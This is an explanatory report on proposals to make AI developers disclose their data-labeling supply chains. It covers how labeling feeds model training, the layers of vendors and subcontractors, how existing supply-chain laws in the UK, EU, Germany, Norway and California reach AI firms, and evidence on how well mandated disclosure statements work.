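# Should AI developers be required to disclose their data-labeling supply chains?

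## How AI data labeling is bought, and how disclosure is meant to work

Data labeling is human work that produces training material for artificial intelligence. It includes tagging images, writing example answers for a chatbot, comparing the chatbot's replies, and writing criteria for others to grade them. The companies that build large AI models buy much of this work from labeling vendors, which are companies or online platforms that often use subcontractors. Outsiders can rarely find out who did the work, in which country, for what pay, or under what instructions.

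Calls for a law requiring disclosure of this chain have come largely from people concerned with labor. *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, draws on interviews with experts who favored mandatory labor disclosures like those some countries require of mining and oil companies. Another argument for disclosure is that data labelers help determine how a model behaves, so a record of their work might help outsiders judge whether the model is safe, or whether its developer has described its training truthfully.

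### What data workers make

*Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the British charity Privacy International, divides the training of a language model into three stages. In the first, the model learns patterns from an enormous collection of unlabeled text, much of it from the web. Most of the human labor goes into the other two, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which turn a general text predictor into a model that answers questions usefully.

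Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. A data worker can help prepare the model for that question in several ways. She can write a good answer, and the developer can train the model to imitate thousands of such examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. She can read two of the model's answers and mark the better one. These pairwise comparisons are used in reinforcement learning. If she is a pharmacist, she can write grading criteria. For example, the answer must mention that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, must mention kidney disease, and must not tell the user to stop taking the blood-pressure tablets. A grader, often another model, checks each new answer against the criteria, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that meet more of them.

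Experts also write whole tasks. A pharmacist might supply patient records that contain a hidden dosing error, along with a way to check whether the model has found it. The model attempts the task many times, and the developer reinforces the attempts that succeed. Developers use safety ratings, which mark text as harmful or harmless, to filter training text, to train the separate programs that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and to teach the model which requests to refuse.

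Privacy International distinguishes workers who label generic material from subject experts such as doctors and lawyers, but notes that both do technically the same kind of work. Someone who sees only the finished dataset may therefore be unable to tell which group produced it. This matters when a developer advertises the expertise behind a model.

### Human feedback and AI feedback

People can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a second model, called the reward model, to estimate their ratings. Data workers first compare a limited number of outputs. The developer uses their choices to train the reward model to predict how highly people would rate outputs that no one has rated. The main model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

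The raters' judgments and mistakes thus affect many outputs they never saw. So do the labeling instructions, the written rules for how data workers should judge or write answers. If the instructions favor cautious medical answers, the reward model will tend to score caution highly in conversations that no rater read.

AI feedback replaces some of the raters. The developer writes a set of principles and has a model use them to compare responses. This is faster and cheaper than hiring people, but people still write the principles and check samples of the model's verdicts, and the model may have learned from earlier human ratings. A developer could therefore disclose a complete list of vendors and still omit much of what shaped the model. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) treats it as vital to know whether an AI system created a piece of data,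 because a model that takes in synthetic data carries risks of its own.

### From developer to data worker

AI developers buy labeling from outside vendors. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists data annotators such as Scale AI and Mercor alongside the chip makers and cloud companies that developers depend on. There are two main types of labeling vendor. Outsourcing firms such as Sama employ or contract workers, sometimes in an office, to deliver a service to a client. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker offer tasks online to a large pool of independent contractors, who are paid by the task or project. Technology companies in richer countries typically send this work to the global South. Most data workers there find their tasks through global crowdwork platforms, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026).

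In a hypothetical job, a developer in California wants 50,000 comparisons of answers to everyday medical questions. It writes labeling instructions and hires an American vendor. The vendor shortens the instructions, keeps half of the work for its own platform and passes the other half to an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. There, a rater on the night shift opens a project with a code name, reads two answers, picks one and briefly explains her choice. The outsourcing firm checks a sample of her choices. The vendor discards ratings from raters who disagree too often with the majority, then sends the developer a file of questions, answers and choices that identifies each rater by number.

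| Party | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its purpose, its original instructions, the vendor's price | Who the subcontractor is, what the rater earns, how the vendor changed the instructions |
| Vendor | The client, the subcontractor, the prices at both ends | How the ratings will enter training, who the individual raters are |
| Subcontractor | The raters' names, hours and pay | The final client, the purpose of the project |
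| Rater | Her tasks, her pay, the instructions as they reached her | Whose model she is training, where to take a complaint beyond her employer |

Some real supply chains have gaps like these. Privacy International cites a 2023 investigation by The Verge, a technology news site, which found that some Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI. Some of them could not tell what their labels were for, and the projects had names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". By contrast, a Sama worker in Nairobi told the journalist Marché Arends that she worked inside Meta's own software, which tracked her productivity and her bathroom breaks. Arends (2026) reports in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that when Meta ended the contract and Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies, Meta said that Sama was the employer, and Sama pointed to its compliance with Kenyan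 law. Everyone in that chain knew that Meta was the client, but this did not settle who was responsible.

AI developers use so many labeling vendors that outsiders struggle to see the whole supply chain. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research center SOMO, Silva used press reports, union statements and company publications to identify at least 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but their raters may work elsewhere. Silva could count only relationships that had become public, so the true figures are probably higher.

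Critics largely agree about why the subcontracting layers exist. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, describes them as a deliberate arrangement for extracting value from workers, and GIZ regards them as a way of escaping accountability. The layers may also have a practical purpose, since a developer that needs 200 Finnish speakers for three weeks has good reason to go to a company that already has them. Whichever explanation is right, a large developer could usually learn more about its supply chain than it does. Silva found that a single client sometimes provides between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, and a customer of that size can include questions about subcontractors and workers' pay in the contract.

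### Three kinds of law

Governments have three main instruments for dealing with abuses in a company's supply chain, and the debate about AI often runs them together.

A reporting law requires a company to publish what it does about a risk, but doesn't require it to do anything. The standard example is the UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015, which requires large companies to publish an annual modern slavery statement about forced labor in their operations and supply chains. A company may lawfully state that it has taken no steps. GIZ groups the Act with voluntary codes and certificates rather than with the binding supply-chain laws of continental Europe.

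A due diligence law requires a company to look for harms in its supply chain and act on them, and usually penalizes companies that don't. France's 2017 law requires a company to publish a "vigilance plan" and carry it out. Courts can order the company to comply, and workers or campaign groups can sue. Norway's Transparency Act of 2022 combines due diligence with a right to ask the company questions, which it must answer within three weeks.

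An import ban stops goods at the border. Under American law since 1930, customs officers stop shipments of goods made with forced labor. The importer does not have to publish anything, but it cannot bring the goods into the country to sell them.

Due diligence laws normally include a duty to publish. The French law introduced publication and legal liability together, so if conduct improves under it, the improvement may not be due to disclosure alone.

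### From publication to changed conduct

A pure reporting law relies on other people to supply the pressure. The fullest account of how that should happen comes from three scholars then at Harvard and Boston University. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen policies of what they call targeted transparency, in which a government makes organizations publish specific facts in a standard form in order to reduce a specific risk. They describe an "action cycle" that runs from the company to the user of the information and back. For a rule on data labeling it comes to five steps:

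1. The developer publishes the information.
2. Someone reads it.
3. The reader can compare it with other developers' reports, or with last year's.
4. The reader can act on the comparison.
5. The developer notices and changes its conduct.

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County show the cycle working. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display an inspector's grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat, can compare it with the one next door without any training, and can eat elsewhere. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) cites research which found that A-graded restaurants gained revenue, C-graded ones lost it, hygiene improved and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. The paper distinguishes between a policy having effects, which means that people change their choices, and being effective,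 which means that those changes significantly advance the policy's aim.

Disclosed figures can easily be unsuitable for comparison. American factories must report their toxic emissions in pounds, which doesn't account for how poisonous each chemical is. Fung and colleagues also note that some reported reductions came from new methods of estimation. Similarly, an AI developer could report "hours of expert review" and raise the figure by loosening its definition of "expert".

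The closest precedent for data labeling may be the American rule on hazardous chemicals at work. Since 1983, manufacturers have had to tell employers who buy their chemicals about the dangers, and employers have had to pass that information on to workers. Workers got limited use from it. Surveys found that they understood about 60 percent of a typical data sheet, and many could neither change jobs nor persuade a manager to use something else. Employers made more use of it. In a 1992 federal survey, 30 percent said they had switched to less hazardous chemicals because of the information. In data labeling the buyer is the developer, so requiring vendors to inform developers might accomplish something even if few members of the public read the reports.

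Companies sometimes change their conduct before anyone reads their disclosures. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites chemical companies that, once required to disclose their pollution, cut it before the public reacted. A developer that must name its subcontractors has to find out who they are, and may dislike what it learns. This can improve conduct, but only if the rule requires facts that the company does not already have ready to publish.

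The second and fourth steps are weaker for labeling than for restaurant hygiene, because a chatbot user who reads a report on raters' pay is protecting a stranger rather than, like a diner, their own health. Weil and colleagues see an important role for third parties such as campaign groups in such cases, but warn that these groups' agendas may differ from the interests of the people they speak for. Third parties also have to know that the information exists. In consultations across Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia, GIZ found that labor organizers and local policymakers often knew little about existing European supply-chain laws.

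Fung and colleagues would use disclosure only where uneven results are tolerable. Congress banned leaded gasoline instead of labeling it and letting drivers choose, because some children would otherwise have gone on breathing lead. By the same reasoning, forced labor should be prohibited. Disclosure is better suited to differences in pay above a legal minimum or in raters' professional backgrounds.

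In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider surveyed studies of loan terms, medical consent, consumer contracts and other fields, and concluded that compulsory disclosure regularly fails to improve decisions. Each document contains more than people can absorb, and it competes with all the others for their attention. Lawmakers keep requiring more disclosure because it costs the treasury almost nothing and offends few people. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, for example, passed the US Senate by 92 votes to zero. Worse, a disclosure law can take the place of a better one. The 2010 paper still accepted that some disclosure works, such as the Los Angeles restaurant grades. Ben-Shahar was blunter in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

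One reviewer in The Regulatory Review replied that the two had overreached and left out many cases in which disclosure does seem to work. Another reviewer there agreed that disclosure mostly fails, but argued that it fails because there is no regulation behind it, and that disclosure hides this lack.

Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique concerns ordinary people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or an operation. It applies less to labor inspectors and professional auditors, since Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it. Their account of lawmakers still applies fully to AI, because a legislature that wants to appear active on data labeling will find a reporting law the easiest thing to pass.

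### Four audiences and three aims

Whether the five steps connect depends on who reads the disclosure. *Improving Labor Transparency in AI through Worker Inclusion*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, starts from the premise that different people need different information. Data-labeling disclosures have four audiences. The public and customers need something short and comparable, and among them the businesses and governments that buy AI services in bulk have the most power to insist on terms. Regulators can use long, confidential filings and can impose penalties. Auditors, outside specialists who test a developer's systems or statements, need documents and data they can check against each other. Data workers need to know who the final client is and where they can send a complaint. They may also need help using that information.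 In the chemical case, Fung and colleagues found that every documented instance of disclosure changing workers' behavior came from a unionized firm.

A disclosure rule could serve any of three aims. The first is better working conditions, which requires disclosing the names of vendors and subcontractors, places of work, pay and contract terms. The second is safety auditing, where the auditor needs to know who labeled the data, how the vendor checked the labels and which labels a machine produced, to judge whether the data suit their use. The third is checking alignment claims, which are a developer's public statements about how, by whom or by what rules it shaped a model's behavior. If a developer says that doctors taught its chatbot to answer medical questions, an auditor would need the labeling instructions, evidence of the raters' qualifications and some of the feedback data (ratings,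 comparisons and corrections).

Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* links the first two aims by stating that the conditions under which people produce data directly affect the quality and safety of the resulting AI. That is plausible, since a tired rater working against a timer will make more mistakes, but the statement comes without measurements. Even if it is correct, the two aims require disclosing different documents. The developer in the invented example could publish the Nairobi firm's name and its lowest wage without showing an auditor what the raters had to treat as a good medical answer. An auditor would need the full instructions for that, and those don't include what the night shift earned.

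## Which supply-chain laws reach data labeling

None of the main supply-chain laws mentions data labeling. Legislators wrote them in general terms, mostly with factories, farms and mines in mind. Whether a developer must report on its labeling vendors, or investigate them, depends on how large a company has to be for the law to apply, whether the law covers services or only goods, which harms it concerns, and how far down the chain the company has to look.

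In *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, a note he wrote as a Harvard law student, Johnston (2025) argues that several European laws cover at least the largest AI companies, but that American laws do not cover their AI services. Since then, the EU has raised the size thresholds in its directive and postponed its start, and the German government has begun to cut back its own law. The table shows the laws as of late 2026.

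| Law | Companies covered | Do services count? | What the company must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2010 | Retailers and manufacturers doing business in the state, with worldwide receipts over $100 million | No | Publish its efforts against slavery and trafficking in its direct supply chain | Court order; no fine |
| UK, 2015 | Companies doing business in the UK with turnover of at least £36 million | Yes | Publish a yearly modern slavery statement | Court order; no fine |
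| France, 2017 | French companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries | Yes | Publish a vigilance plan and carry it out | Court order with a running penalty; damages |
| Australia, 2018 | Companies based or doing business in Australia, with revenue of at least A$100 million | Yes | File a yearly statement on set topics | No fine in the 2018 act; the minister can name the company |
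| Germany, 2021 | Companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany | Yes | Look for risks, act on them, take complaints | Fines, up to 2 percent of turnover for the largest companies; exclusion from public contracts |
| Norway, 2022 | Companies in Norway, or taxable there, that meet two of three size tests | Yes | Carry out due diligence, publish an account of it, answer questions | Orders and fines |
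| Canada, 2023 | Larger companies that make, sell or import goods | No | File a yearly report on forced and child labor | Fine of up to C$250,000 |
| EU directive, as amended in 2026 | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover; others with over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU | Yes | Look for harms, act on them, publish a yearly statement | Fines, capped at 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

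### Laws limited to goods

California's law applies to any large "retail seller and manufacturer", which must describe its efforts against slavery in the "direct supply chain for tangible goods offered for sale". Johnston concludes from dictionary definitions that a company selling only access to a chatbot is neither a retailer nor a manufacturer. The law covers Google and Microsoft because they also sell devices, but they need only report on the supply chains for those devices. Google, for example, can leave out the people who rate its chatbot's answers.

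He suggests that campaigners could try to widen the law's scope in court. If a shoe company uses AI to draft its sales contracts, a judge might count the AI provider as part of the direct supply chain for the shoes. But he thinks the law's purpose weighs against this reading, because the legislature referred only to physical products even though California was already home to hundreds of technology service companies in 2010. The word "direct" is another obstacle, because even if the AI provider counted as the shoe company's direct supplier, the labeling vendor would be one step further away.

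Canada's act has the same gap, because it covers companies that deal in goods, and their reports concern forced and child labor in producing those goods. The American import bans, the general one of 1930 and the 2021 act aimed at China's Xinjiang region, also refer to goods and merchandise, and a file of ratings sent from Nairobi to California involves no shipment for customs officers to stop.

### The British and Australian statements

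The UK's Modern Slavery Act applies to companies of any staff size that supply "goods or services", do some business in the UK and have a worldwide turnover of at least £36 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both have London offices and far more revenue than that, so the act probably covers both today. Johnston does not find this to be true of the German or Norwegian law. He mentions the British and Australian acts only in passing, as relatively narrow.

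These laws cover only slavery, forced labor, trafficking and similar abuses. A rater on a Nairobi night shift might earn too little to live on and spend her hours reading descriptions of violence, but be free to quit. Her situation is probably not modern slavery, and the developer could truthfully report that it had found none. A forced-labor law can therefore require the right company to make a statement without covering the most common complaints about the work.

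The British act suggests topics for the statement but lets the company choose what to cover. Australia's act requires each statement to describe the company's structure, operations and supply chains, the risks of modern slavery in them, what the company did about those risks and how it assesses whether those actions worked. The government publishes the statement on a public register. A developer that covered the required topics conscientiously would have to mention data labeling, but would not have to name its vendors.

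### France and Germany

France's law covers suppliers and subcontractors of services as well as goods, and it applies to human rights and health and safety generally. An American developer is unlikely to fall under it, because the employees counted must belong to a French company and its subsidiaries. The duty is also limited to suppliers with whom the company has an "established commercial relationship", so a vendor that supplied 200 Finnish speakers for three weeks might not qualify.

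Germany's act would be the better fit. It defines the supply chain as "all products and services" and every step, in Germany or abroad, necessary to provide them. Johnston concludes that it applies to Google and Microsoft, which reported about 2,500 and 3,000 employees in Germany in 2021 and 2023. It does not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which had far fewer than the required 1,000 employees there.

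Two parts of the German act weaken his conclusion about labeling. First, the duties fall on a particular legal entity. If Google's German staff work for a German subsidiary, the subsidiary has to examine its own supply chain, but the parent company in California may have bought the labeling for Google's models. The subsidiary could argue that its parent is the direct supplier and the labeling vendor an indirect one. Second, a company must regularly check its direct suppliers, but under section 9 it has to examine indirect suppliers only when it has "substantiated knowledge" of a possible violation. Newspaper investigations can provide such knowledge, so the act works best for labeling that journalists have already exposed.

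A German government bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag as *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*, would delete the duty to publish an annual report under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG). The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) that the deletion would apply retroactively from January 2023, when the act took effect, and that the regulator switched off its online reporting form in November 2025. The bill would also abolish nine of the thirteen offenses that can lead to a fine, according to *Sustainability immediate relief for companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*, a notice from the German chamber of auditors (WPK).

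Companies would still have to look for harms. Freshfields' *Balancing ambition and mitigating bureaucracy*, another law firm's briefing, lists risk analysis, preventive measures, remedies and a complaints procedure among the surviving obligations, and notes that the regulator could still order a company to comply and penalize it for refusing. Germany is dropping the duty to publish but keeping the duty to act, the reverse of the British arrangement. Under the new rules, a German company could investigate its labeling vendors thoroughly without any outsider learning of it.

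Enforcement was light even before these changes. As of September 2025 the regulator had not fined anyone, according to Mondaq's *German Government follows up on promise to change German Supply Chain Act*, and the act gives victims no right of their own to damages. By mid-August 2026 the Bundestag had held a first debate on the bill but had not voted on it, so the old act was still in force. But ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, an investigation by the public broadcaster ZDF, found that only 38 people were working on supply-chain checks in the responsible department, which has 101 posts. The economics ministry, which oversees the regulator, had written that it welcomed the department's staff being used elsewhere.

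The act's scope may shrink as well. In July 2026 Germany's governing coalition agreed to adopt the EU directive's new thresholds, which would leave about 150 companies covered (van Rinsum 2026, *Reformpaket der Koalition*, in the newspaper taz). *Rechtsgutachten Grabosch Umsetzung der CSDDD in DE* (Grabosch 2026), a legal opinion for a campaign alliance, estimated that about 95 percent of the 4,800 to 5,200 companies now covered would drop out, leaving about 250.

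### Norway's right to ask

Norway's size tests are low. A company must meet two of three thresholds: sales of 70 million kroner, a balance sheet of 35 million kroner, and 50 full-time employees. Foreign companies must also be liable to tax in Norway, which is harder to meet because it generally requires a fixed place of business there. Johnston finds that Google and Microsoft meet this condition but that OpenAI and Anthropic did not when he wrote, although both sold services to Norwegians.

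The most useful provision for data workers may be the right to ask questions. "Any person" can write to a covered company, so the Nairobi rater could ask Google how it deals with low pay at its labeling vendors, if she knew that Google was the client. The act counts subcontractors and services as part of the supply chain. A company can refuse some requests to protect business secrets, but it can't use that reason to withhold what it knows about actual harm to human rights.

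### The EU directive after the 2026 amendments

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires member states to write its rules into national law. Johnston points to Article 3, which extends a company's duties to upstream partners' activities related to "the provision of services", including "the development of the product or the service". On any ordinary reading, developing a service includes rating a chatbot's answers so that the developer can train it.

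The directive also covers more harms than the modern slavery acts. Its annex includes safe working conditions, a living wage for employees and an adequate living income for the self-employed, so a labeling vendor can't take its raters outside the directive by calling them independent contractors.

Johnston's argument is now weakest on company size. He used the original thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic would soon cross the turnover threshold if they hadn't already. The amending directive of February 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. For companies from outside the EU, the only size test is whether their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion.

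At $1.17 to the euro, the threshold is about $1.75 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in late November, so the company would cross the threshold if 3.5 percent of its sales came from the EU. For Anthropic, Johnston cites an early 2025 projection of up to $34.5 billion in revenue by 2027, and about 5 percent of that would have to come from the EU. Both shares seem easy to reach for a company that sells across Europe. Johnston's conclusion that the directive will cover both developers probably still holds after the amendment, because their revenue has grown faster than the threshold. A European developer with a billion euros in sales and 2,000 employees would be exempt.

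Companies do not have to comply with the directive until July 2029. When Johnston wrote that neither company appeared to be fully complying with its "pending" obligations, member states had until July 2026 to pass their laws. They now have until July 2028. The test for foreign companies is based on the financial year before last, so sales in 2027 will matter more than sales in 2026. The duty to publish an annual statement starts with financial years beginning in 2030, so the first required statements should appear in 2031.

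The amendments also changed how thoroughly a company must investigate its supply chain. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the company first surveys the whole chain to identify the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, "based solely on reasonably available information". It then examines those areas in depth. At this second stage, it may ask business partners only for information it needs. If a partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company may ask only when it can't reasonably get the information another way.

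A developer could easily meet that last condition for data labeling, because so little about it is public. The first stage is the greater problem. Reporters have written a lot about labelers in Kenya, so a developer that surveyed its supply chain honestly would be unlikely to miss them. It might miss a subcontractor in a country that reporters haven't covered, particularly if its contract with the vendor doesn't require the vendor to name subcontractors. A developer that chooses not to require those names has less "reasonably available" information to start from.

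If the company finds harm that it cannot stop by other means, it must suspend the business relationship, where its contract allows, and draw up a stronger plan for correcting the problem. While that plan has a reasonable chance of success, the company can keep buying without risking a penalty. This could benefit data workers, who tend to lose their jobs when a client leaves, but it also lets a developer continue for a long time on the basis of a plan. The company must review whether its measures are working at least every five years, or sooner if there is reason to think they are not, but labeling projects often last weeks.

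Member states have to set the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The amendments deleted the EU-wide rule on when a company is liable for damages, so whether a data worker can recover damages will depend on the national law that applies to her case.

### Reaching a developer through its customers

Johnston also argues that a law can reach an AI developer indirectly. The German insurer Allianz gives its employees a customized version of ChatGPT, and Volkswagen has built ChatGPT into its cars. Germany's act covers both companies. He reasons that if OpenAI is part of their supply chain, they have to consider human rights in OpenAI's supply chain too.

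The argument is stronger for Volkswagen than for Allianz. The German act covers the steps "necessary" to provide a product or service, and Johnston relies on Allianz's statement that the tool makes its staff more productive. An insurer can sell policies without a chatbot, so a court could well decide that the tool is not necessary. Volkswagen, however, sells the chatbot as part of the car. Even so, its supplier is OpenAI, and the labeling vendors are further down the supply chain, where German law requires action only on substantiated knowledge. Under the amended EU directive, a carmaker surveying its worst risks would probably examine cobalt mines and battery factories long before the work of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers.

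A large customer can also use its contract to demand answers about labeling, even if the law doesn't require it to. Johnston thinks AI companies are unlikely to give up business customers to avoid such scrutiny, because the lost revenue would cost them more than compliance. However, the customer would have to care enough about data labeling to ask.

### What AI developers publish about their suppliers

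Johnston compared four companies' public documents with these laws. Microsoft and Google published annual supply-chain reports. In its 2024 *Supply Chain Integrity Statement*, Microsoft measured itself against the German and Norwegian acts and the Australian, British and Canadian modern slavery laws. Google did not go through the laws one by one in its 2024 *Supplier Responsibility Report*, but it has said it based its supplier policies on standards from the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that issues guidelines for multinational companies.

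He counts both reports in the companies' favor, mainly because thorough checks on hardware would do much to prevent harms such as forced labor in mining. He adds that the software side of the supply chain needs further scrutiny. His account of the reports does not discuss labeling vendors. Silva's list of labeling intermediaries serving the two companies suggests how much more such a report could disclose without any new law.

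OpenAI's supplier code of conduct, dated October 2023, lists principles that suppliers must follow. Johnston objects that it does not define "supplier", and that OpenAI published neither the number of incidents it had dealt with nor how it checked compliance. Without a definition, a reader can't tell whether the code applies to a Nairobi outsourcing firm that labels data for OpenAI but has a contract only with OpenAI's vendor. He found no readily apparent supplier code for Anthropic, whose published commitments concerned harms from the use of AI.

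These gaps do not prove that either company broke a law. The EU obligations had not begun, and a company can check its suppliers without publishing the results. But a supplier code states what a company expects of its suppliers, not whether a particular vendor pays a living wage.

### Room for a rule on data labeling

Johnston mostly proposes changing the wording of existing laws. California could add services to its act and extend it beyond slavery to other rights, such as fair wages and psychological safety. European countries could state that their laws cover the software side of AI as well as the hardware, and drop any requirement that a company have a physical presence.

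Under the EU amendments, Article 4 bars member states from setting general due diligence or reporting duties that diverge from the directive's own. They may still pass rules that are more specific in aim or field, "including by regulating specific products, services or situations". A national law requiring developers to disclose their labeling vendors seems to fit that exception, although a developer would probably contest it. The European Commission has until March 2029 to specify what the annual statements must contain, and could include subcontracted labor. In 2031 it must report on whether to lower the thresholds again and whether high-risk sectors need their own rules.

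A US executive order in December 2025 called for a minimally burdensome national policy on AI and suggested a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Johnston thinks it is unclear whether the order covers rules about suppliers, but he expects it to make both state and federal laws harder to pass.

Voluntary standards come closer than the statutes to naming data workers. Partnership on AI's *AI and Human Rights* reports that the OECD has incorporated the group's guidelines on data work into its forthcoming due diligence guidance for AI. Companies can ignore OECD guidance in most countries, but Norway's act requires due diligence "in accordance with the OECD Guidelines", so a Norwegian regulator could use the new guidance to judge whether a company such as Google had vetted its labeling vendors closely enough.

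## What companies write when the law makes them report

British law lets companies decide almost everything that goes into a modern slavery statement, so the best guide to what an AI developer would write about its labeling vendors is what companies in other industries have written under similar laws. Researchers have scored such statements since 2012, mostly those of retailers, manufacturers and large listed companies. Their samples therefore show how companies respond to a duty to report, but not how they describe data labeling.

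### How researchers score a statement

The method is called content analysis. Researchers collect statements from a sample of companies, such as 100 listed companies. They draw up a coding scheme, a list of topics with rules for awarding points, and score each statement against it. Often two people score the same statement separately and then settle their differences.

The simplest studies are compliance counts, which record whether the company published a statement, whether a director signed it and whether the homepage links to it. Two readers will seldom disagree about these points, but deciding whether a text is boilerplate is harder. One workable test is to call a text boilerplate if it still fits after the company's name is replaced with another's. Specific text no longer fits, because it contains a detail that belongs to one company and that an outsider could in principle check, such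 as a number, a place or an event.

Alder and Birch are two invented AI developers. Alder publishes this statement: "We have zero tolerance for modern slavery. All our suppliers must follow our code of conduct. We assess risks regularly, carry out appropriate due diligence and train relevant staff."

Birch publishes this: "We buy data labeling from six vendors, which use 11 subcontractors in Kenya, Colombia and the Philippines. We think withheld pay at the subcontractors is the greatest risk. Outside inspectors interviewed 140 raters at four of them. A firm in Nairobi had kept back two weeks' pay from 31 raters who resigned, and it repaid them in August."

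Suppose a coder scores both on the six topics the British act suggests, giving each topic zero points if it is missing, one if the text is general and two if the text is specific.

| Topic | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and supply chain | 0 | 2 |
| Policies | 1 | 0 |
| Risk assessment | 1 | 2 |
| Due diligence | 1 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 0 | 2 |
| Training | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 12 | 4 | 8 |

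Each developer covers four topics, so counting topics alone would rank them equal. Some points are debatable. For example, a strict coder might deny Alder its point for due diligence, since Alder doesn't mention a single check. Research teams decide such cases differently, so a score of 40 percent in one study may mean something quite different from 40 percent in another.

Reading the statements by hand is slow, so some researchers have tried to automate it. *AIMS.au* (2025), from the Mila institute in Quebec, is a dataset of 5,731 Australian statements with labels on individual sentences, for training and testing language models. According to the paper, telling concrete measures from vague claims was still challenging for language models. Models have improved a great deal since then and may now do better.

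### California's retailers

California's law requires disclosure on five topics: assessing risks in the supply chain, auditing suppliers, having direct suppliers certify that their materials comply with the law, holding staff and contractors to company standards, and training. The law took effect on January 1, 2012. Over the next ten days, Birkey and colleagues (2018), in *Mandated Social Disclosure*, searched the websites of 105 publicly traded retailers with stores in the state. They gave each retailer one point for general text on a topic and two for extensive text.

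Birkey and colleagues call the companies' response more symbolic than substantive. Most of the companies, 87 in all, had posted a disclosure, and 78 of those covered all five topics. But only four wrote extensively on all five, and 50 did not write extensively on any. The average score among companies that disclosed was 5.67 out of 10, and a company could get five points by writing one general passage on each topic. Nearly half had also left out the homepage link that the law requires.

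Even their "extensive" text was often not very specific. The pharmacy chain CVS Caremark earned two points on risk for writing that its supplier policy followed international labor conventions and banned forced labor, and that outside auditors checked compliance. It did not name a supplier or country in the passage, or give any findings. Destination Maternity, a clothing retailer, got one point for writing that it was wary of countries with poor human rights protections and that it or a third party periodically visited selected vendors. Another reader could reasonably have given both the same score, and neither passage is nearly as specific as Birch's statement.

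Investors' reactions may partly explain the vagueness. The retailers' shares fell 2.29 percent relative to the market around the two days when the state senate passed the bill and the governor signed it. Clothing and shoe retailers, whose supply chains had drawn the most criticism, lost 3.22 percent. Birkey and colleagues suggest that managers who expect investors to dislike exposure will reveal little. Yet the clothing and shoe retailers also disclosed more, scoring about two points higher than comparable companies. If AI developers behave the same way, a developer already in the news over its labelers in Kenya will disclose more than one whose vendors have escaped attention.

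### British statements since 2016

The longest record for Britain is *Modern Slavery Act* (2021), a review by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that had collected more than 16,000 company statements over five years. Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, reported in November 2016 that only 62 of the first 700 companies to submit statements had met the Modern Slavery Act's three core requirements: board approval, a director's signature and availability on the company's website. The nonprofit estimated that by 2021 three in five companies covered by the act were reporting at all.

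It also scored the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London exchange, on 54 indicators. The average score was 31 out of 100, although the retailer Marks & Spencer scored 78. Companies did worst on showing whether their efforts worked, with an average of 17 percent. About three quarters reported having a channel for complaints, but none reported receiving a complaint about modern slavery through it. It seems more likely that the workers concerned didn't know of the channels or didn't trust them than that they had nothing to complain about.

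The Resource Centre cites Aramark, a catering and facilities company with 270,000 employees, as an example of bare compliance. Aramark's statement was lawful because it had the necessary approval, signature and link, but it mostly discussed the company's use of an auditing platform in general terms.

The best evidence on repetition comes from a consultancy. For Ergon Associates' *Modern slavery reporting* (2018), researchers went back to 150 companies whose statements they had scored in April 2017. About 18 months later, 81 of them had published a new one. Of those 81, 58 percent had made substantial changes, 30 percent had made minimal ones, and 12 percent had changed only the date. The last two groups make up the 42 percent of updates that changed little or not at all. That figure flatters the companies, because it leaves out the 69 with no new statement. Only about 47 of the original 150,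 under a third, had published something substantially new. (The act sets no deadline, so the others had not necessarily broken it.)

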